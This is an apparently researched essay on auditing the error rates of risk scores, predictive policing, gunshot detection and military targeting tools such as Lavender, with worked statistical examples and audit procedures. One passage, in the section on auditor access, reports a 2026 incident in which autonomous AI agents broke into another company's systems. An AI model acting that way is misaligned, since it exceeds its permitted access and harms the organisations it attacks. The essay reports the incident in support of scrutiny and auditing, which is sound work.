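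*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that calibration errors in image analysis generally grew as the base rate moved away from the one in development, and that thresholds tuned on development data no longer suited the new conditions. Adjusting the scores to the new base rate restored good calibration, even when the researchers' estimate of that rate was somewhat off. To make this correction, an agency still has to estimate its own base rate, and few claimed figures help with that.

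### When low precision is not a good objection

A tool's precision depends on the base rate among the cases it screens, and prior screening can raise that rate a great deal. A search for something rare therefore does not always produce mostly wrong flags. If police run the tool in the first table only on people against whom they already have other evidence, and one in ten of those people is a real target, its precision is 91%, however rare real targets are in the country.

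The same calculation applies to a second check after the flag. At a base rate of 0.1%, the tool makes 90 right flags and 999 wrong ones. If analysts then examine each flag with the same error rates as the tool, they keep 81 of the right ones and about 10 of the wrong ones, so 89% of the remaining flags are right. Together, the tool and the analysts miss 19 of the 100 targets, compared with 10 for the tool alone. This assumes that the analysts' mistakes are independent of the tool's. An analyst who looks at the same travel records as the software, and finds the same journeys suspicious, will remove far fewer errors. The defence of SKYNET as a source of leads depends on whether the analysts' mistakes were independent, and no published figures show whether they were.

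Low precision can also be acceptable if acting on a flag does little harm and can be undone. Acting on flags is worthwhile, on average, if the precision times the benefit of acting on a right flag exceeds the share of wrong flags times the harm of acting on a wrong one. At a precision of 8%, the benefit has to be more than 11.5 times the harm. A text message reminding someone of a court date could easily meet that condition, because a needless reminder does almost no harm, but weeks in jail are much harder to justify.

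In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this kind of reasoning for the automated screening of air passengers' records. About five in six of the people flagged were false matches, according to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022). The court let the system continue, with limits, and held that its suitability essentially depended on staff properly checking the results themselves. In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), the legal scholars Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula object that the court never said how many false matches would be too many and never addressed the base rate. They also doubt that officials facing thousands of false matches can examine each one meaningfully.

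## Checking what was counted as a correct answer

The calculations so far have treated the label, or recorded outcome, as the truth, but it is often only a stand-in. Nobody has a list of everyone who commits a crime, so developers of risk scores compare their forecasts with arrests, charges or convictions. Armed forces judge their strikes by their own assessments of who died. A tool can match such a record closely and still be wrong about what its users want to know, or it can be more accurate than a comparison with the record would show.

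### Arrest, charge and conviction as stand-ins for offending

An offence leads to an arrest only if police learn of it and find a suspect. Prosecutors then drop some cases, and courts acquit some defendants. This clears some innocent people but also lets some guilty ones go unconvicted. These stages also take time, so a conviction may come after a two-year follow-up has ended.

Suppose a tool flags 100 people and 60 of them offend again. If police arrest 30 of the 60, prosecutors charge 20 and courts convict 12, the tool's precision is 60%, 30%, 20% or 12%, depending on which outcome counts as a correct prediction. Durham's HART counted any arrest for a serious offence, while the first version of the Most Serious Violence tool counted only charges, so their precision figures are not directly comparable.

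*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines violent crimes that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 58% of murders, 50% of assaults and 24% of rapes and robberies. Most of the analysis covers roughly 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender. Among these, the arrest rate for simple assault ranged from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont. In Tennessee, it was 26% in Memphis and 54% in Nashville.

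These rates cover only crimes that police knew about. In a national survey, victims said they had reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019. If half of the reported violent crimes lead to an arrest, then about one in five of all violent crimes does.

Some of the variation may come from record-keeping, since some agencies may not submit incidents that end without an arrest. Some states also require an arrest when police respond to partner violence. These are further reasons why the same behaviour leaves different records in different places, so they don't make arrest a better measure of offending.

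If police miss reoffenders at random, a tool's recorded precision falls but its miss rate stays the same. The tool looks worse than it is because flagged reoffenders who aren't caught are recorded as false alarms. For example, if 200 of 1,000 people reoffend and a tool flags 250 people, including 150 of the reoffenders, its true precision is 60% and its miss rate is 25%. If police arrest half of the reoffenders, whether or not the tool flagged them, the record shows 75 correct flags, a precision of 30%. The miss rate is still 25%, since 25 of the 100 people arrested had no flag.

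Uneven policing can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 people are on probation in each of two districts:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend again | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, people police arrest | 40 | 20 |
| Risk the tool states for each person | 4% | 2% |

The tool rates people in North as twice as risky, which matches the arrest record. Its stated risks are perfectly calibrated to arrests, and its AUC for predicting them is 0.59. For predicting actual offending, its AUC is 0.50, no better than chance, because the risk of offending is 10% in both districts. A tool that correctly gave everyone a 10% risk would appear to overstate the risk when checked against arrests, because a reader would expect 200 arrests and police made 60.

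Memphis and Nashville resemble this example. Fogliato and colleagues expect a score trained on arrests from both cities to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. It might also underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders compared with people who commit assaults, because rapes lead to an arrest less often.

Researchers often validate risk scores against arrests for violence because police have less discretion there than with drug or traffic offences. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence also roughly matches what victims report. Fogliato and colleagues accept that this suggests similar arrest rates on average, but not in every place or for every crime. In their data, police arrested 56% of white and 42% of Black violent offenders. Much of the gap arose because agencies with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests overall.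 Within Memphis and within Nashville, the rates for the two groups were similar. For assault and robbery, arrests may therefore understate offending by Black people, the opposite of the bias critics usually suspect in drug arrests. Applying a single correction to all crimes could make some scores worse.

More data can also make a tool better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain this with two people who have the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences to get the same record, and so is probably less likely to offend in future. But police are more likely to arrest that person again, so a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests gives them the higher risk score.

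The paper proves that, under certain conditions, developers should leave out a feature that is linked to more arrests but less crime, or the reverse, among people who are otherwise alike in the data. In simulations where neighbourhood had only a weak effect on behaviour, leaving it out made the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting behaviour. The researchers also used data on 25,918 real felony arrests, but they had to simulate who went on to offend because no database records that. Judging whether a particular feature does harm therefore depends on assumptions that developers can rarely check. Still, a higher AUC for predicting arrests is not enough to show that a new version of a tool predicts crime better.

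### Selective labels

If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime while free. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call outcomes "selective labels" when an earlier human decision means they are known only for some cases. Money also affects whose outcomes are known. A judge may set bail, and defendants who cannot pay it may stay in jail (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

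Suppose a tool rates 200 defendants as high risk. Judges jail 120 of them and release 80, and police rearrest 24 of those 80. A validation study that uses only the released defendants would report a precision of 30%. If none of the 120 jailed defendants would have been rearrested, the true figure is 12%, and if all of them would have been, it is 72%. The 30% is right only if the jailed defendants would have been rearrested at the same rate as the released ones. Judges may have known things that are not in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom or a relative's offer of a place to stay. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information makes evaluations misleading, and that many existing methods assume there is none.

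Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which makes use of the fact that some judges release more people than others. Imagine that two judges each hear 100 similar cases:

- The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, and police rearrest 18 of them.
- The strict judge releases 80, and police rearrest 15.
- The evaluators take the lenient judge's 90 releases and remove the 10 that the tool rates as riskiest. If 6 of those 10 were among the people rearrested, 80 releases and 12 rearrests remain.

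At the strict judge's release rate, the tool would have led to 12 rearrests instead of 15. The evaluators don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done, because they know the outcome for everyone the lenient judge released. The comparison requires that courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, that judges differ enough in leniency, and that release has the same effect on a defendant whichever judge orders it. It cannot test a policy of releasing more people than the most lenient judge does, and it doesn't measure the tool's precision among all defendants.

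According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), both this study and one by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used contraction to show that algorithms can reduce reoffending more than some judges do. Kleinberg and colleagues also filled in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. This assumption holds only if judges saw nothing important outside those records, so the researchers also tested what would happen if the jailed defendants were riskier. Another approach assumes a bad outcome wherever several decision-makers consistently turn a case down. That may be reasonable when the decision-makers are right, but it would hide any mistake they share.

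Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) use the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to extrapolate from real judges to a hypothetical one who releases almost everyone. Their method could cover the defendants that contraction leaves out, but it assumes that the pattern among real judges continues beyond the most lenient of them.

All of these repairs replace missing outcomes with an assumption. When judges see information that isn't in the data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range for a tool's performance. To get a single figure, it assumes that defendants with the same recorded facts are equally risky whether or not the judge released them, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release.

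Randomised trials help with part of the problem. If judges see a score only in randomly chosen cases, researchers can compare the results of decisions made with and without it. But D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that researchers can still only estimate a range for the error rate of a system that nobody has put into use, such as one that decides without a judge.

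### Feedback between patrols and records

A crime forecast can change the record that people use to check it. Suppose two identical map squares each have ten recorded crimes a month. A tool flags one, and officers patrolling it record two crimes they would otherwise have missed. The record now shows twelve crimes in the flagged square and ten in the other, so the forecast looks right, and the tool uses those numbers for its next forecast. Patrols that deter crime can instead make a correct forecast look wrong.

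Lum and Isaac (2016) studied this loop in *To predict and serve?*, using drug crime in Oakland, California. In two mostly non-white, low-income areas, police made about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere in the city. The researchers estimated actual drug use by applying a national health survey to a simulated population with Oakland's demographics, and found that drug use was spread much more evenly than arrests. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. When the researchers added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols, the algorithm assigned an increasing probability to most crime happening in those places.

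A gap of 200 to 1 in arrests is too large for errors in the survey to explain easily. However, the estimates measure drug use, and street dealing may be more concentrated. Lum's summary of the work, HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, states the assumption that drug users commit drug crimes where they live. The 20% increase was also assumed, so the simulation shows what the loop would do if patrols had that effect, but not how large the effect is. PredPol replied in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively.

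*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the loop mathematically. In its model, one officer patrols either area A or area B each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded in each so far. If the officer finds a crime, it is added to that area's record. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the initial records and on chance, so the records never reliably show that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B eventually receives all the patrols.

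B's share of patrols can take a very long time to grow. In this model, the ratio of B's records to A's grows roughly as the tenth root of the growth in A's records. If both areas start with equal records, B gets 60% of patrols once A's records have grown about 58-fold, but 90% only once they have grown about 3.5 billion-fold. The loop works much faster if old records expire and the crime rates are further apart. In a simulation of two Oakland areas where 1% of records disappeared each day, nearly all patrols were going to the busier area within 1,000 days, although its correct share was 57%.

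Residents' reports weaken the loop because people can report a crime even where no officer is patrolling. When reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, compared with the correct 57%. The error is much smaller, but the calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction for the crimes that patrols discover. If officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, and the crime rates are equal, they might record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine in each. In simulations, the correction brought the forecasts close to the correct shares, although those from PredPol's algorithm remained noisy. It needs accurate data on where officers went, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work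 if reports and discoveries do not reflect true crime rates.

Defenders of crime forecasting can therefore fairly object that a model fed only on victims' reports of burglary or car theft avoids much of the feedback loop, because patrols don't create those records directly. But victims report crime more readily in some places than in others, and Lum and Isaac name trust in the police as one reason. If patrols change that trust, they will also change the number of reports. Even without feedback, a model can be wrong from the start if victims report half the burglaries in one area and nearly all of them in another.

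### Who counts as a fighter

After a strike, investigators often cannot tell whether a dead person was a fighter. Such a case is unresolved, meaning that later evidence neither confirms nor refutes the system's flag. Gunshot alerts are also unresolved when officers find nothing.

Suppose an army kills ten people whom a tool had flagged. Investigators identify four as fighters and one as a civilian, but cannot identify the other five. The error rate is 10% if the army counts those five as fighters, 20% if it leaves them out, and 60% if it counts them as civilians. From this evidence, the army can conclude only that the rate is between 10% and 60%.

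A broad definition of membership also lowers the recorded error. If "member" includes drivers, cooks or any man seen with fighters, more flags count as right even though the tool has flagged the same people. The 90% figure for Lavender, for example, depends on whom the Israeli army counts as an operative.

Press investigations describe both practices in American operations in Somalia. The strikes are not known to have relied on a decision-support tool, but records made in the same way could be used as labels for one. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led US special operations in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept that military-aged males counted as legitimate targets if they were with suspected members of the armed group al-Shabab in a place that the United States considered supportive of the group. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the operations, disputed this description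 but would not explain its standards, citing operational security.

The error rate for a strike depends on how the dead are classified, as an AFRICOM file obtained by The Intercept shows. After a strike on 2 August 2018, AFRICOM announced that it had killed four "terrorists" and no civilians. According to the file, AFRICOM had assessed only two of the four men as armed, and "circumstantial factors" linked three of them to al-Shabab. Amnesty International interviewed seven people, including witnesses, and concluded that three of the dead were civilians, a businessman and two well-diggers. The share of wrongly classified dead is zero by AFRICOM's public count and 75% by Amnesty's. If the fourth man was a civilian and the file was right about the other three, it is 25%. AFRICOM rejected Amnesty's finding and cited a report on a Somali website that AFRICOM considers sympathetic to al-Shabab.

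AFRICOM first reported that a strike on 1 April 2018 had killed five terrorists, but a year later acknowledged that two of the dead were a woman and a child. An error rate calculated before the correction would have counted those two deaths as successes. Even a rate based on the corrected count would not measure how often targets were misidentified, because civilians may die beside a correctly identified target.

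Counts of civilian deaths also differ widely. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reported in 2020 that AFRICOM had acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia in more than a decade, while the monitoring group Airwars counted between 71 and 139 since 2007. Airwars included incidents that AFRICOM had confirmed or for which Airwars had found at least two credible sources. Two credible sources are a lower standard than proof, and the Airwars count includes ground raids as well as air strikes.

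In 2017, General Stephen Townsend, then commander of the coalition against Islamic State and later head of AFRICOM, wrote that Airwars's claims were often "unsupported by fact" and that the coalition assessed every allegation in detail. Researchers who reviewed AFRICOM's procedures found that it had evaluated 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. A spokesperson said that AFRICOM could not reach areas held by al-Shabab, had other ways to assess allegations, and was reviewing several earlier decisions in light of Airwars's findings. Lack of access is a good reason to leave a case unresolved, but it is not evidence that the dead were fighters.

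## Designing an audit of a tool in use

When existing records are incomplete or biased, auditors have to establish the facts of a sample of cases themselves. Medical researchers have long done this to evaluate diagnostic tests, and many of the methods and warnings below come from their work.

### The procedure

1. Write down the question, the unit and the threshold before looking at any results. An audit weighs evidence against a stated claim, a scope and a set of criteria, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) explains. For a gunshot system, the question might be what share of last year's alerts followed real gunfire, with one alert as the unit. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, warn that researchers who pick the best-performing threshold afterwards are likely to report too high an accuracy,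 especially in small studies.
2. Obtain the full log. It should list every case the tool screened, with its score, the time, the software version and what the user did next. If an agency keeps only the flags, nobody can measure the misses. For medical AI, the STARD-AI checklist includes an item on whether researchers store a tool's outputs so that others can audit them.
3. Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged cases. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a simulation of audits in fraud screening, sets conditions for using such samples to put a limit on the error rate. Among other things, auditors must select cases with a constant probability, and must not choose the period after seeing where the errors fell. A vendor that offers its best month breaks the second condition.
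4. Judge each case on evidence that does not come from the tool. For a gunshot alert, that could be shell casings, witnesses or hospital records, but not the recording that the software classified. The judges should not know the score or whether the tool flagged the case, since that knowledge may sway them towards the tool's answer, as Cohen and colleagues note.
5. Report the results by subgroup, and name the subgroups in advance. Someone who compares ten equally accurate districts with the city average, at the usual 5% significance level, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "difference" that is only luck.
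6. Compare the tool with what the agency did before. If the old method and the tool each pick 10,000 cases and agree on 7,000, only the other 3,000 on each side can show which is better, so auditors can concentrate on those.

### Flags that nobody can confirm or refute

Suppose a tool has screened 1,000,000 cases and flagged 10,000 of them. Auditors draw 400 flags at random, confirm 240, refute 60 and cannot resolve the other 100. As with the unidentified dead after a strike, the result depends on how they count those 100:

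| Treatment of the 100 unresolved flags | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as wrong | 240 / 400 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 240 / 300 | 80% |
| Count them all as right | 340 / 400 | 85% |

The 80% is correct only if unresolved flags are right as often as resolved ones, which is doubtful for many tools. False gunshot alerts, for example, may be harder to resolve than true ones, because a gunshot often leaves casings and a slammed door leaves nothing. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* says that ignoring indeterminate results can bias an accuracy estimate unless they occur at random. It also says that up to 40% of results are indeterminate for some medical tests, so 100 unresolved flags out of 400 is not extreme. An audit should therefore report both the 60% and the 85%.

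Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is about 5 percentage points for the 60% figure and 3.5 for the 85% figure, so the precision of all 10,000 flags could be from about 55% to 88%.

A sample of 1,600 flags would halve the sampling error but would not narrow the 25-point gap between the bounds. The auditors would learn more by returning to the 100 unresolved flags. Resolving 80 of them would shrink the gap to 5 points.

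Margins of error are wider for subgroups. If only 40 of the 400 flags concern one ethnic group, the margin for that group is about 15 points at a precision of 60%. To compare groups, auditors need to sample more heavily from the small ones, then weight the results so that the overall figure still describes all flags. Repeated flags on the same person also widen the margin, because they add less information than flags on different people.

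### Why misses are harder to measure

The same tool left 990,000 cases unflagged. Suppose the auditors sample 2,000 of these and find 2 that the tool should have flagged. That is 0.1% of the sample, which implies about 990 misses in total. But with a count of only 2, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.012% to 0.36%, or roughly 120 to 3,600 misses.

The miss rate is just as uncertain. With a precision between 60% and 85%, the tool made 6,000 to 8,500 right flags. Its miss rate could therefore be as low as 1% (120 misses and 8,500 right flags) or as high as 38% (3,600 misses and 6,000 right flags), and sampling error in the precision would widen that range. The false positive rate is much less uncertain. The 1,500 to 4,000 wrong flags are between 0.15% and 0.4% of the cases that the tool should not have flagged.

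An audit that finds no misses in *n* random cases can rule out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For 2,000 cases, the limit is about 0.15%, or 1,485 possible misses among the 990,000. To show that there were fewer than 100, the auditors would have to check almost 30,000 cases without finding one.

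Reviewers' mistakes also matter more here. If the people who check the 2,000 cases wrongly classify one in a thousand as a true case, they will report about two misses even if the tool made none. Auditors should recheck every apparent miss, ideally with different evidence.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, raises the minimum estimate of misses but hardly changes the maximum. Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged cases have scores in that band. The auditors check 1,000 of these and find 20 true cases, then check 1,000 of the other 950,000 and find none. The band alone probably contains between 490 and 1,230 misses, which raises the minimum from 120 to 490. But by the 3/*n* rule, there could be up to 2,850 more among the low scores. The maximum hardly changes because it depends on how many low-scoring cases the auditors check.

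### Verification bias

If police or soldiers investigate only the cases a decision-support tool flags, calculating its error rates from those investigations produces verification bias. The true cases it missed stay out of the record, so its miss rate looks lower than it is. The non-targets it correctly left alone are also missing, so its false positive rate looks higher than it is. The same bias occurs in medicine, where doctors often order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only after an abnormal screening test, and accuracy is then calculated from the patients who had both.

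Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. The last column applies the rates found by biopsy to everyone with the same scan result, which gives 50 missed cancers out of 117, or 43%. The false positive rate falls from 42% to 9%. Counting only the patients who had a biopsy therefore understates how often the scan misses cancer and overstates how often it raises a false alarm.

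This correction is fragile because it multiplies a very small count. The corrected miss rate would be 23% if the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers, and 13% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected miss rate of zero, but one missed case would have raised it to 30%.

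The correction also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. The equivalent assumption is unlikely to hold in policing, because officers also search unflagged people who seem suspicious for other reasons. Those people are probably guilty more often than unflagged people in general, so the correction would overstate how many guilty people the tool misses. Random sampling of unflagged cases avoids this problem because suspicion doesn't affect who is checked.

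Verification bias is common even in studies by researchers trained to look for it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* examines three studies of how well police officers recognise people who have taken drugs. In two of them, verification bias arose because laboratories tested only people who had failed the officers' evaluation, so a drug user whom the officers passed could never count as a miss.

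An audit that checks every case can still get error rates wrong if flagged and unflagged cases get different checks. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray. For the other 74, researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. An audit of gunshot detection would have a similar flaw if it sent investigators to every alert but, where there was no alert, assumed that no gun was fired unless someone called the police. It would overlook shootings that the system missed and nobody reported.

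### When acting on a flag changes the outcome

Some flags are about the present, such as whether a face belongs to a wanted person. Acting on such a flag does not change the answer, but it can destroy the evidence, as when a strike leaves no identifiable remains. Forecasts are harder to audit because acting on them can prevent the predicted event, as when a patrol deters a burglary. For a similar reason, Cohen and colleagues advise medical researchers to report any treatment given between a test and the check on its result.

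One solution is to run the tool silently for a period, recording its flags without showing them to anyone. Another is to act on only a random subset of the flags. Suppose a tool flags 200 people as likely to commit a violent offence, and caseworkers offer help to a random 100. If 40 of the people not offered help commit such an offence, the tool's precision is 40%, give or take about 10 points. If 30 of the people offered help do, the help may have prevented ten offences. An evaluator who looked only at the people offered help would have put the precision at 30%.

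Even this trial is too small to show that the help works, because the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 13 points either way. Ignoring a flag that pointed to an imminent shooting would also be indefensible. Withholding action is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the response helps, or when the agency cannot respond to every flag and can choose which ones to act on by lottery.

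### What auditors learn from outputs, logs and the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, auditors can enter inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's internal workings, and grey-box access lets them inspect only some of those workings. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information such as code, training data, documents and deployment details.

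Logs have no settled place in this scheme. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts them as grey-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) as outside-the-box. For a field error rate, they are the most important record, so an audit report should state exactly what the auditors had:

| Access | What auditors can find out | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
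| Queries to the tool | Errors on their own test cases; whether changing one detail changes the score | How often the tool is wrong on the cases it meets in use |
| Logs of use | Precision and misses, by checking random samples; changes of version or threshold; what users did with flags | Why the tool made an error |
| Model, code and training data | Leakage, coding errors and the influence of each input | What was true of each case |

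The results of a black-box audit may not reflect how a system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know about the tests can change the outputs on the test cases and leave the underlying flaws in place. Cen and Alur (2024) therefore seem to go too far in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* when they say the results are sure to reflect behavior in practice, which is part of their argument that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Querying the Most Serious Violence tool would also have been a poor way to find its coding error, because the error was in the definition of the training data.

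Extra access helps with some audit questions more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to audit small classifiers and varied how much access each network had. One task was estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If the auditing network was large enough, more queries cut the error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

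In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no predictions detected this no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50 however many queries they made. Seeing the underlying score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and access to all the internal layers raised it by roughly another 0.11.

The classifiers had only five inputs and used artificial data. They are closer in size to a court's risk score than to software that searches satellite images, so the results may not carry over to military tools. A difference in predictions between groups also doesn't establish a difference in error rates. To find out whether a tool is wrong more often about one group, auditors need independent evidence about individual cases, which they can't get from more queries or access to the model.

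The conditions placed on auditors' access can limit an audit as much as the technical level of that access. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation that followed a 2026 incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

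DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, was more open with external auditors. When people raised concerns about the fairness of one of its algorithms, it gave the auditors the data and documentation they needed. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), such audits can lead to redress for the people affected.

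## Military targeting figures and the evidence from strikes

No armed force is known to have published a targeting-tool audit that meets these standards. Outsiders have to rely on a sample check that Israeli intelligence officers described to journalists, a few test results for Maven, and records of who died in strikes.

### Lavender's 90%

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers trained it on data about known operatives, and it searched the population for people with similar features. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, explains how to build a "target machine" of this kind. Its examples of suspicious features include sharing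 a WhatsApp group with a militant, as well as changing phones every few months and moving house often, which many civilians also do in wartime.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified 90% of them as affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. *'The machine did it coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) gave the same account in the Guardian, and Ynet repeated the 90% figure from there. The Guardian report relies on the same six officers as the first investigation, so it does not independently confirm it.

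The 90% is a precision, because the staff checked only flagged people. They drew the sample at random, which was good practice, and with 300 names the margin of error would be only about three points either way. It is much less clear what they counted as a correct answer. +972 describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere says the other 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to the military wing.

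The training data had the same problem. A source who worked with the data science team said the data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on their communications is more likely to flag other people who communicate like them. If the checkers also used a loose definition, they would have marked those flags as correct. Suppose they approved 270 of 300 names, but 45 of the 270 were police officers or rescue workers. Fighters would then make up 75% of the sample.

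A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said the army also lowered the threshold for attack on days without enough targets. He said the list reached 37,000 names at its peak, and that its length depended on "where you set the bar" for an operative. Unless staff repeated the check after each change, the 90% figure applied to an earlier list. As a hypothetical example, a list of 20,000 names with 2,000 wrong would be 90% correct. If the army then added 17,000 names and only 60% of them were right, the longer list would contain 8,800 wrong names, and its precision would be 76%.

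The army could have the right name and still track the wrong person. Tracking software, including a system called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person seemed to have entered his family home. But people in Gaza often lost their phones or gave them away. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, whom the army then bombed at home. Checking names against intelligence files could miss this error. If 90% of names were right and 90% of phones were still with their owners, only 81% of the people tracked would be operatives. According to the officers, they only had to check that a junior target was male before bombing his home. This check took about 20 seconds and would not have revealed that a man was carrying someone else's phone.

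The Israeli military rejects this account. The Conversation reports that the military told the Guardian it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database. The military told +972 that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify each target. If analysts did so, the share of wrong targets among the people attacked could be well below 10%. The AI Incident Database also records that the military "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

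A 2023 lecture makes the first part of the denial harder to accept. The head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that the army had used in Gaza in May 2021. It ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, and staff set the threshold. He also said that people make the final decisions, which agrees with the military's statement. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports unless Israel grants access to its systems.

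### Why 10% of 37,000 is not a death toll

If the 10 per cent error rate in the sample applied to the longest version of the list, which had 37,000 names, about 3,700 of those names were wrong. This figure does not estimate how many people were wrongly killed.

The army did not kill everyone on the list. One officer said it bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save munitions. This is hard to reconcile with the account that the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Another source said the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands of names some weeks later. Nobody can convert an error rate for names into a number of deaths without knowing how many flagged people died.

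The 3,700 also excludes people killed alongside the targets. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The Israeli military denies using a fixed allowance and says it assesses each target individually and does not attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. For example, if 1,000 strikes each killed one flagged person and five relatives, and 900 of the flagged people were operatives, the tool would have misidentified 100 people, but 5,100 of the 6,000 dead would be civilians. +972 cites UN figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war came from 1,340 families, an average of 4.6 each. Those figures cover all strikes, including ones unrelated to Lavender.

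In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported on an internal Israeli intelligence database of fighters. That May, the database listed about 8,900 named members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted roughly 53,000 deaths, so named fighters made up about 17% of the total. The Israeli military said figures in the article were incorrect but did not specify which ones.

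If the database is roughly complete, the 17% suggests that most of the dead were civilians, but it does not measure Lavender's accuracy. In the example of 1,000 strikes, fighters would be 17% of the dead if every flag was right and each strike killed five bystanders, or if half the flags were right and each strike killed two. The total also includes people killed by artillery, in ground fighting and in strikes on buildings, and the database may omit fighters whom the army never identified.

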